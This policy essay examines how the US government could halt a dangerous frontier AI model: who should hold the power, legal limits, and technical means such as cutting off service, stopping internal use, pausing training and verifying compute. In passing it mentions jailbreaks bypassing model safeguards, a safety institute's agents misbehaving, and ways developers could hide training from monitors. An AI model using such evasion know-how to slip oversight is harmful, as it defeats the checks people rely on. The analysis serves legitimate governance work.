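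Anthropic has an internal policy for reporting breaches of its safety policy and protecting the people who report them. Such a policy can help staff get a fault repaired quickly, but the company writes it and can change it. Staff also need somewhere else to report problems if their managers ignore them, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did before the Hugging Face hack.

Aviation shows that people will report their own mistakes to a government that can punish them if it keeps the reports separate from the punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots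 were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the programme to NASA, which has no power over pilots.

NASA now receives around 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, and it removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA keeps its full power to ground an aircraft, and the airline still has to repair any reported fault.

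An AI version could follow the same rule. A body outside the Commerce Department would receive reports from employees and testers, and officials could use the information to order a new test or halt a model. They could waive penalties for an honest mistake that a developer reported promptly, but they should not promise to leave the model on sale, because a company could then keep selling a dangerous product by reporting its flaws.

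Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers' employees than for pilots. Any of thousands of pilots could have reported a confusing approach to an airport, while only a dozen people might know that a particular filter failed on a particular day. Removing a name would not hide the source from an employer that could see who had opened the file. The receiving body could wait until it had several similar reports, or request the same records from every developer, so that the request did not reveal who had complained. Neither method works well in an emergency, when officials have to question one company immediately, so an employee who raises an urgent alarm would have to rely on legal protection against retaliation.

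## Who should hold the power, and what limits it needs

Whoever receives an alarming evaluation report has to understand the tests, decide within days, and withstand pressure from a president who dislikes the company or a company that wants the report ignored. No American office is good at all three. The candidates to hold the power are CAISI, the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the President, and a new independent agency.

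### The state of CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI probably knows more about testing frontier models than any other civilian office in the US government, but it is tiny. It had roughly 30 staff in July, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). In November ABC News put its budget at $10 million a year. At the recent pace of six frontier models in three months, its entire budget would come to about $420,000 per model. UK AISI has about eight times the budget and more than a hundred technical experts.

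CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also its acting director. By November CAISI had still not resumed publishing its findings on AI models.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved in running CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI around April. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce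 Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

Supporters of the change think it could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that political staff will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Without published reports, outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

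UK AISI is not legally independent either, since it is part of a government department and answers to ministers. But it has kept publishing, including an account of its own agents' misconduct, and its directors' warning to the Prime Minister became public within a day. This openness depends on ministers allowing it, and American officials ended CAISI's public reporting without changing any law.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes an enlarged centre, which it calls CAISI+, with 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million. Building it would cost another $155 million to $275 million, partly for a computing facility secure enough to hold a developer's model weights. The director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of senior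 national-security officials.

A right for testers to warn the President directly would address one failure of June 2026, when CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision to block Anthropic's models. The White House's recent changes instead have testers report to the President's staff, which lets those staff direct the testers.

### Why the tester should not sign the order

Deciding whether to stop a model requires weighing the danger found in testing against the harm to the hospitals and businesses that use the model and to allies who would lose access. Testers have no special skill at this. A tester that had ordered a halt would also find it awkward to report two weeks later that the danger was smaller than it looked. And if a bad score stopped a model automatically, people with an interest in the outcome would put pressure on the testers.

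Separating the tester from the official who can order a halt does cause delay, and the official may ignore the tester. Mine inspectors both look for dangers and order work to stop, but their orders affect a single site and usually concern dangers that anyone there can see, which isn't true of a halt to a frontier model.

In June the government already had CAISI to test models and Lutnick to make the decision. Separating the two roles did little good because nothing required Lutnick to obtain CAISI's findings or explain why he disagreed with them. A law could require the decision-maker to do both.

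Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, argues that Congress must provide for a credible evaluator and the legal authority to act together. Rasser expects officials who lack that authority to keep using ill-suited emergency tools, and expects them to impose restrictions based on unchecked claims if there is no credible evaluator. Rasser would have one new agency both evaluate models and act on the results, with accredited outside evaluators validating its findings.

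### The five candidates

CAISI could issue an order fastest after a finding. But the Commerce Secretary can remove CAISI's leader at will, so the Secretary would in practice control any halt power CAISI held, without having to sign the orders.

The Secretary of Commerce oversees CAISI and already has staff who enforce export controls. According to Rasser, the June order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble, so the department can act quickly. But it also exists to promote American business, which could make a Secretary reluctant to halt a successful exporter's product. The Secretary of Homeland Security has less of that conflict and, through CISA, knows better which utilities and hospitals an attacker could reach. But CISA has no comparable expertise in biology or automated AI research and would need CAISI's help with both.

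A president can see intelligence from every agency and overrule departments that disagree. Voters can remove a president, but courts have less control over a president than over a cabinet secretary. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the President's own actions. If a secretary holds the power, the president can still pressure the secretary, but an official at least has to sign a reasoned document that a judge can examine.

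Rasser's independent agency would use CAISI as its technical core. It would normally spend 30 days reviewing a model before release. After a credible and acute warning, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order, with a full written decision due within 30 days. Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough because the agency would be checking one specific claim against tests it had already done. That timeline is realistic for a jailbreak, but not for a claim that a model helps novices make a pathogen, unless a suitable trial is already under way.

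The agency would also have a range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require only a repair and monitoring. If a model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the developer might have to limit access and keep better logs. The agency would temporarily restrict a model if someone could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, and would issue a full emergency order for an acute threat to national security. If Anthropic's account of what happened in June is right, the company would have had to repair a filter. If the account of David Sacks, the former White House adviser, is right, the flaw was serious enough for the agency to restrict the model at once. The agency could not tell from a list of remedies which account was right, so the 72-hour check matters more.

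Fixed terms now give the agency's leaders less protection from dismissal than they once did. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not stop a president from firing the single director of the consumer-finance regulator. In 2025 the Court let President Trump remove members of two labour boards while their lawsuits continued. Congress should therefore assume that a president may be able to replace the agency's leaders, and rely more on public findings and judges.

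| Candidate | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong, but about 30 staff | Days | Weak; the Commerce Secretary can replace its leader | Weak; it has stopped publishing |
| Commerce Secretary | Can draw on CAISI | About a day in June 2026 | Weak; serves at the President's pleasure | Senate confirmation, hearings and courts |
| Homeland Security Secretary | Strong on infrastructure; needs CAISI for biology | Probably days | Weak; serves at the President's pleasure | Senate confirmation, hearings and courts |
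| President | Can draw on every agency | Hours | None from politics | Elections; limited court review |
| Rasser's agency | Potentially the best, once staffed | 72 hours for a specific claim | Strongest, if its fixed terms survive in court | Public findings, courts, audits and periodic renewal by Congress |

The independent agency seems best in principle but would take time to build. The Federation expects even an enlarged CAISI to need more than 18 months to reach full capacity. For an emergency before then, the Commerce Secretary is the most practical choice, provided the law protects CAISI's findings from interference by the Secretary and the White House.

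### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

People who fear abuse of a halt power can point to how the government treated Anthropic in a dispute unrelated to dangerous-capability evaluations. When Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of endangering American lives. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even on civilian work. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

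The government says it could not rely on a supplier that might restrict its product during a military operation. Two of three D.C. Circuit judges accepted this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case about a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the contract allowed. The majority rejected the retaliation claim. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) summarises the distinction in its headline: the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its speech.

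A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had reached the opposite conclusion about the designation under the other law. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its ‘arrogance’" in criticising the government. She saw no articulable basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also held that the government had denied Anthropic the hearing it was due beforehand, Techdirt reports.

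Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the majority gave the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), agrees that the majority misread the statute, objecting that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

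Whichever ruling survives, "reasonably feared" is too weak a test for a halt, because a mistaken halt takes the model away from everyone, whereas a government that wrongly distrusts a supplier can buy from someone else.

The dispute also makes the June shutdown look suspicious, since it hit the same company three months after the designation. Rasser recalls that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" with "a god-complex". But there is no direct evidence that the June order was retaliation. It came from a different department and followed a real jailbreak, and the White House soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

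The Center worries more about what officials could do in secret. They might give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. They might also demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. None of this is known to have happened, but any of it would be hard to detect because the administration has not published its framework.

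### Influence from industry

A halt power could also end up serving the companies it is meant to control. Critics predict that a new agency would be captured in this way, and Rasser replies that the June shutdown was already an example. In Rasser's account, the chief executive of Amazon, which competes with Anthropic in developing AI models, took the jailbreak findings privately to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The government then acted without any publicly known independent validation.

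Amazon is an unlikely saboteur, though, because it is Anthropic's investor and supplier and could lose from the shutdown too. Rivals are also among those best able to find a flaw in a model, so ignoring their warnings would be a mistake. A better rule would require them to disclose their financial interests and someone independent to reproduce the result, before an order if there is time and within days of it if there isn't.

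Dependence on the companies it tests is a more ordinary way for an agency to be captured. CAISI has $10 million a year and can hardly refuse the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised government testers in June. But a tester that runs its experiments on a company's computers may hesitate to publish findings that damage the company. Rasser would therefore fund the agency from taxes instead of industry fees, use several competing evaluators, and make officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had overseen. The waiting period could discourage recruits, since developers employ so many of the people with the right skills. Rasser would fill some posts with staff on loan from the NSA and the national laboratories.

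### What each limit would prevent

Requiring written findings stops officials from changing their reasons later. American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the explanation it gave at the time, so a Secretary who cited a jailbreak could not defend the order months later by citing Chinese espionage. Calvert (2026) warns in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* about officials who make flimsy security allegations against businesses and attack them on social media. Such allegations are easier to expose when officials must describe the evidence in their findings.

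The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence is unclear. A developer might never be able to prove its model safe, so Rasser puts the burden on the government throughout and would end any restriction that lacked an independently validated finding. Under this rule, a dangerous model could return to the market because the tests were inconclusive. Requiring less evidence for a restriction's first few days would reduce that risk.

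Expiry dates guard against inertia, since officials who fear blame for lifting an order too soon may leave it in place. Under Rasser's plan, an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. That is fair to the company but risky if the testing body is small. UK AISI had to suspend its most dangerous cyber tests for part of 2026. If the same happened to CAISI, an order could lapse because nobody could check the company's repair. The law could let a judge grant one short extension in such a case.

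Courts are the main protection against an official with a bad motive, because a judge can demand the internal record and compare it with the public explanation. They can act quickly. Anthropic sued in March and by late that month had won a temporary block on Hegseth's measures in California, according to Techdirt. A final ruling takes much longer, and the Washington court ruled six months after the designation. Most emergency orders would be over by then, so the early hearing matters most. The FRONTIER Act would postpone that hearing until after a final order.

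Notice to Congress prevents officials from using the power without the legislature's knowledge. The members who oversee intelligence can read classified evidence that a company's customers cannot. But notice alone doesn't let Congress stop an order. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override one. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), however, Congress has been able to cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which a president who supported the order could veto. Congress would have more control if every order ended after a fixed period, such as six months, unless Congress passed a law extending it.

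Publication exposes favouritism, because people can compare how officials treated two models with the same fault. Officials can't publish a working jailbreak, but they could keep the technique in a classified annex and publish the type of danger, the tests, the tester's conclusion and the conditions for lifting the order. Rasser would require an unclassified version of every finding. CAISI's silence since the summer suggests that the law has to require publication, because an agency that is merely allowed to publish can be told not to.

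### Free speech and prior restraint

Even a carefully limited law would face constitutional challenges, the least settled of which concerns the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI model or its answers count as speech. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the model weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read. They expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the people who use it. The First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Court struck down a restriction on mail containing foreign communist propaganda because Americans were entitled to receive it.

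If a model's answers are speech, an order to switch it off resembles a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". An evaluation report would rarely prove harm to that standard. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another paper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

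The government's best reply is that it would be restricting what a model does, not the ideas it expresses. Courts have upheld limits on software that breaks copy protection because the limits were aimed at its function. That argument fits a model that carries out cyberattacks better than one that explains how to grow a pathogen, because in the second case the explanation itself is the danger. For a model that gives such explanations, the government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. But that ban covered help to named groups, whereas a general shutdown would also stop millions of people from using the model to write letters and computer programs. An order to restore a filter or block a class of dangerous answers would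 be much easier to defend.

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval system as an administrative restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. These conditions come largely from cases about film censors and city permits. In 1971 the Court required customs officials who seized imported photographs as obscene to go to court within 14 days. If a judge applied the same reasoning to AI, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be at risk of being struck down.

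A halt to training might raise fewer difficulties, because an unfinished model has no customers whose speech the order would cut off. A developer could still argue that creating information counts as speech, as the Supreme Court said in a 2011 case about prescription records.

### Due process and clear authority from Congress

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond beforehand. A developer can argue that even a short halt does lasting harm, because customers move to a rival and may not return. But the government may act before a hearing in a real emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld immediate orders closing dangerous surface mines, partly because operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An operator who asked for temporary relief was entitled to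 an answer within five days. A halt order with a similar deadline would probably survive a due process challenge, but one that left a developer waiting for weeks without explanation would be more vulnerable.

The other challenge is that Congress never gave the executive this power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political importance. According to Rasser, the legal-software company Legion LegalTech relied on the doctrine in its suit over the June order. The argument is that no export-control statute mentions AI models, and that shutting down a product with customers worldwide is a major decision.

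The government can answer that Congress wrote export law broadly because nobody can list future technologies, and that judges usually defer to presidents on national security. The Supreme Court's February ruling against President Trump's tariffs weakens the argument about deference, since he had also defended the tariffs as a response to foreign emergencies. A new statute that named frontier models and described the permitted orders would largely remove this objection, but it would not settle the disputes over speech and due process.

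## Whether a halt can be carried out

Even a lawful order based on good evidence works only if somebody can turn the model off. Shutting it down is fairly easy when one company runs the model on its own service, harder when the company uses it only internally, and impossible once strangers have the weights.

### A model on its developer's own service

Engineers cut off a hosted model's users by stopping the developer's computers from passing requests to that model. They don't have to destroy anything, and the company's other models can keep running, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. An official can check the cutoff by requesting the model from an ordinary customer account, but also needs the company's access logs to detect a private connection kept open for a favoured client.

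The order to Anthropic was harder to obey than a complete ban would have been, because it applied only to foreign nationals. An email address and a payment card don't prove nationality, and a French engineer working in Ohio has an American internet address. Even passport checks would have covered only direct customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that they might also have to control indirect use by foreign employees and contractors, for instance through internal tools or automated agents that send requests to the model. Anthropic would have had to know who was using its customers' software as well as its own. It had no system for doing this, so the order amounted to a complete ban.

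The government may not have objected to withdrawing the models for everyone. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, notes reports that officials had first asked Anthropic to do so, and argues that the order singled out foreigners only because export law does. Nationality was a poor guide to danger, since the order left out American criminals but covered people defending French hospitals. An order aimed at risky behaviour would have been easier to carry out, because a developer can see what users ask for much more easily than it can check their nationality.

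### Limits short of a shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures milder than a halt. A developer can block certain users or serve only approved ones, cap each account's use of the model, remove functions such as web browsing, or forbid high-risk uses.

The right measure depends on the danger. UK AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attack on its simulated company network. If a developer capped accounts at one million tokens a day, an attack that used all 100 million would take 100 days. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish it in one day, so the cap's effectiveness depends on the developer's identity checks. A cap would also do little against someone who needs only a few pages of advice on growing a pathogen, where a filter on biological questions would work better.

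Developers can also move customers back to an older model, which keeps their software working. This only solves the problem if the older model doesn't share it. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Moving everyone to Opus 4.8 would therefore have left that ability available, while removing any others that Fable 5 had and Opus 4.8 lacked.

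These measures work poorly if a developer has to devise them during an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that let the developer restrict service, agreed triggers, a team that watches for misuse, and backup arrangements for customers. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a developer restricts use for everyone except emergency services and energy companies it has already approved. In another, it makes no exceptions, because attackers might break into the approved accounts. From 26 June, a list of organisations could use Mythos 5 under an exception like the one in the first scenario, but officials approved the list two weeks after the shutdown. A list drawn up before the launch could have let defenders keep using the model throughout.

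Officials would also need a rule for choosing among the measures. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that CAISI can test models but no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they go beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they unlock, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. A government could attach a measure to each level of severity. It should set those levels itself, because Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI models.

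### Models served through cloud companies

Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other companies resell access. IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suspended Fable 5, requests sent through a service run by the web-hosting company Netlify began to fail. Netlify only passed requests along, so Anthropic could cut off Netlify's customers without Netlify's help.

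If a cloud company holds its own copy of the weights and can run the model without the developer, a halt order has to bind both companies. Officials would need a list of every route to the model and a test account on each. They could also check the cloud company's bills to see whether it was still charging anyone for the model. Restoring service can also take longer when a cloud company runs its own copy. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for Fable 5's return to its own products, but promised only that the cloud versions would follow "as quickly as possible".

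### Internal use

To stop internal use, a developer has to end employees' access to the model, shut down automated agents that run on it, and remove it from the tools that write and check the company's code. Its security staff would have to do this, possibly against the wishes of researchers whose work depends on the model. Outsiders can't confirm that internal use has stopped by sending the model a question. Electricity use wouldn't show it either, because the same chips could be running a different model for customers.

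Officials would therefore need to read the company's logs or place someone inside the company. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest auditors who work in the developer's offices, as compliance monitors do in finance. They think such auditing would take significant effort to set up, but they see no technical obstacle to protected channels for whistleblowers. Staff reports should work better for exposing use of a forbidden model than for exposing a test that the company had deliberately weakened, because any employee who got an answer from the model would know that the company was breaking the order.

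A complete ban on internal use could also prevent a repair, because engineers need the model to test a new filter. An order should therefore say who may keep using the model and for what. The June order excluded Anthropic's foreign staff, and losing even a few engineers could delay a repair. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban locks most engineers at American developers out of their own best models, because up to 70% of technical staff there are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many of them are citizens or permanent residents.

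### A training run in progress

A developer can pause a training run and resume it later without losing the work already done. Engineers save the current weights and the other numbers the software needs to continue, then stop the job. Even if someone cuts the power without warning, the developer loses only the work done since the last save.

Leaving chips idle during a halt can cost a developer far more than losing some of its work. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Losing an hour's work would cost $200,000, but leaving the chips idle for 45 days, the limit for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would cost $216 million. The developer could reduce that cost by using the chips for something else. Delaying the model's launch could cost even more. If the finished model would have earned $50 million a day, a 45-day delay would postpone or lose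 $2.25 billion in revenue.

Officials can verify that a known training run has stopped much more easily than they can find a secret one. If they order a developer to switch the chips off, the electricity meter will show whether the developer complied. If they let the developer use the chips for other work, they have to find out what that work is. Ansari (2026) reviews the available tools in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that American, European and British arrangements have all relied on developers' own figures for computing use, without an independent way to check them.

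| Evidence | What it can show | Usable now? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Type of chips, hours used, network traffic | Yes | Omits developers' own data centres and runs split among several clouds |
| Software that classifies computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Yes, if the cloud company cooperates | Little testing against deliberate disguise |
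| Power use and infrared images | A large group of chips is running | Yes, roughly | Training can look like a climate simulation |
| Inspection | Which chips are present and what they are doing | Yes | Inspectors need access and expertise |
| Staff reports | What managers told people to do | Yes | Someone has to take the risk of reporting |
| Counters built into chips | How much computing a chip has done | No; perhaps 5½ to 8 years away | No working prototype secure enough for this use |

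Classification software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari. If it wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 large computing jobs that had nothing to do with AI, it would raise 50 false alarms. A flag can help inspectors decide where to look, but it can't prove a violation.

For stronger proof, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning part of the work a company says its chips did and checking that the results match. It also warns that developers are getting better at training one model across many small data centres, which are harder to spot. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that spending can expose a company, for example if an AI developer claims to have used $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. An American developer defying an order would also have to keep its engineers, cloud suppliers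 and accountants quiet. A government could probably hide its own project for longer.

### Copied and derived models

A developer that hosts altered versions of a model for customers can withdraw them if it has kept a list of them. Without such a list, the FRONTIER Act's rule on derived models would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. To identify an altered copy, they would need training records or a comparison of its behaviour with the original's.

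If thieves have taken a model's weights, officials first have to find the computers running them. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing internet addresses and making cloud companies check who their customers are. Police could then seize a rented server in a friendly country. If the copies had spread to many personal computers, finding them all might be impossible. The paper's ideas for that situation include shutting down parts of the electricity grid, which could itself kill people.

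Openly released weights can't be recalled. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. That would hinder people without expensive hardware, since the largest models need many data-centre chips, but it wouldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

Governments can therefore stop an open model only before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and UK AISI issued a joint preliminary assessment of its cyber abilities while the weights were still unpublished. The 11-day gap was long enough for quick cyber tests but much too short for an uplift trial in biology. Neither government could have issued a binding order to Moonshot, a company in Beijing. Governments could require their own developers to leave a longer gap between offering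 a model as a service and publishing its weights.

Such a rule would also delay defenders, who value open models partly because nobody can switch them off. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open models to help fend off an attack.

### What a halt costs users

Nobody has published a full account of the disruption the June shutdown caused. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers still had Anthropic's older models, though Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to rely on either. Halting a model that companies had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

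The developer's investors can also lose money. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic might be worth about $627 billion after 90 days if things went badly. It raised that figure to around $720 billion once the ban ended. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, so the ban mainly lowered the estimate for the bad case. These are one forecaster's figures, and other events could have affected them.

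Hospitals could suffer more serious harm. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a warning about what could happen to hospitals, energy providers and banks. The actual failure of a Canadian telecommunications network in 2022 gives a better idea of the danger. Family clinics couldn't fax prescriptions, book appointments or see patients by video, and vaccination clinics in Toronto lost access to the system that managed vaccinations. A hospital that used an AI model to sort patients' messages might face similar trouble unless it had already tested a replacement. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for better ways to protect such users when a developer has to shut a model down.

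A halt slows cyber defenders, who use the same models to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. Elly Rostoum, writing for the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, reports that the security expert Katie Moussouris read the research behind the June order and concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity". Such harm is most likely when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. If the halted model is better at attacking than any other available model, defenders may gain more from the halt than they lose, particularly if vetted defenders can keep using it.

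### Whether a national halt only helps rivals

The main strategic objection is that an American order stops American companies while foreign ones carry on. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict rules on products such as night-vision equipment and commercial satellites encouraged buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives.

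How much a pause matters depends on the size of the American lead over China. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In April 2026, CAISI put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking for one kind of web programming, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

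The headline was exaggerated. The joint test by CAISI and UK AISI found Kimi K3 well behind the best models at cyber tasks, and Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that it was about six months behind overall. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3% in October, but a small difference in scores can take months to close.

Since then, American restrictions on chips and on copying models have made it harder for China to catch up. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*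 (2026). Chinese companies also could not easily speed up to exploit an American pause. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

An 18-day halt uses up at most about 8% of a seven-month lead, or about 15% of a four-month lead. Those figures overstate the loss from an order like June's, because Anthropic and its American competitors could continue their research. But if a 45-day provisional order led to a 90-day final order, and both stopped training at every American developer, the halt would last nearly four and a half months and could use up an entire four-month lead. A halt also forgoes more progress when models are improving faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, stopping all of the company's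 work for 18 days would now forgo as much progress as a 34-day stop once did.

A halt might do more lasting damage by losing customers' trust than by losing a few weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves, and that the Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". These slogans don't show how many customers left. They also report that Chinese open models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. A shutdown in June 2026 can't explain growth that began so much earlier, and low prices probably explain some of it. According to Christakis, leading figures across the French political spectrum responded to the shutdown by calling for less dependence on American technology. A second unexplained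 shutdown would strengthen their case, but a short halt with published reasons and a clear way to end it would give customers less cause to leave.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also dispute the idea that China would race ahead without rules. More than 700 Chinese models had completed the required government filing by the end of 2025, which shows that official review can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But officials also use that review for political censorship, so the filings are weak evidence that Beijing would halt a model over biological weapons risks.

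Foreign competition also limits how long a halt can protect anyone. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Decoder reports that UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities. If the United States halted a model because of a new hacking ability, anyone might be able to download a similar model within half a year. That could be enough time to repair important software, provided defenders start at once and can use the halted model.

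### What allies could add

Allied governments got no notice of the June order, as Christakis complains, and their banks and hospitals lost access along with everyone else. An agreement made beforehand could keep vetted defenders in allied countries on the list of approved users. It could also stop a developer from avoiding an order by launching or training its model in another member country, and it could commit each government to shutting down stolen copies on its own territory.

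The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would be a practical place to start an agreement because its members already share secret evidence. In April 2026 the alliance warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). America's CAISI and Britain's AISI have shown with Kimi K3 that two members can test a model together quickly. The agreement would have to protect that cooperation from interruptions like UK AISI's loss of access to American models in September.

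Allies can also slow rivals outside the agreement by controlling who uses their data centres. American limits on overseas computing have helped to delay Z.ai's next major model, GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

A halt that included China would need much stronger verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that report how they are used, identity checks on cloud customers, and inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ansari finds that the tools such a treaty would need most, including secure counters on chips, are the least developed. Allies could begin a halt without these tools and check one another through inspectors and company records, but they would have to rely mainly on their intelligence services to learn whether China had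 stopped too.
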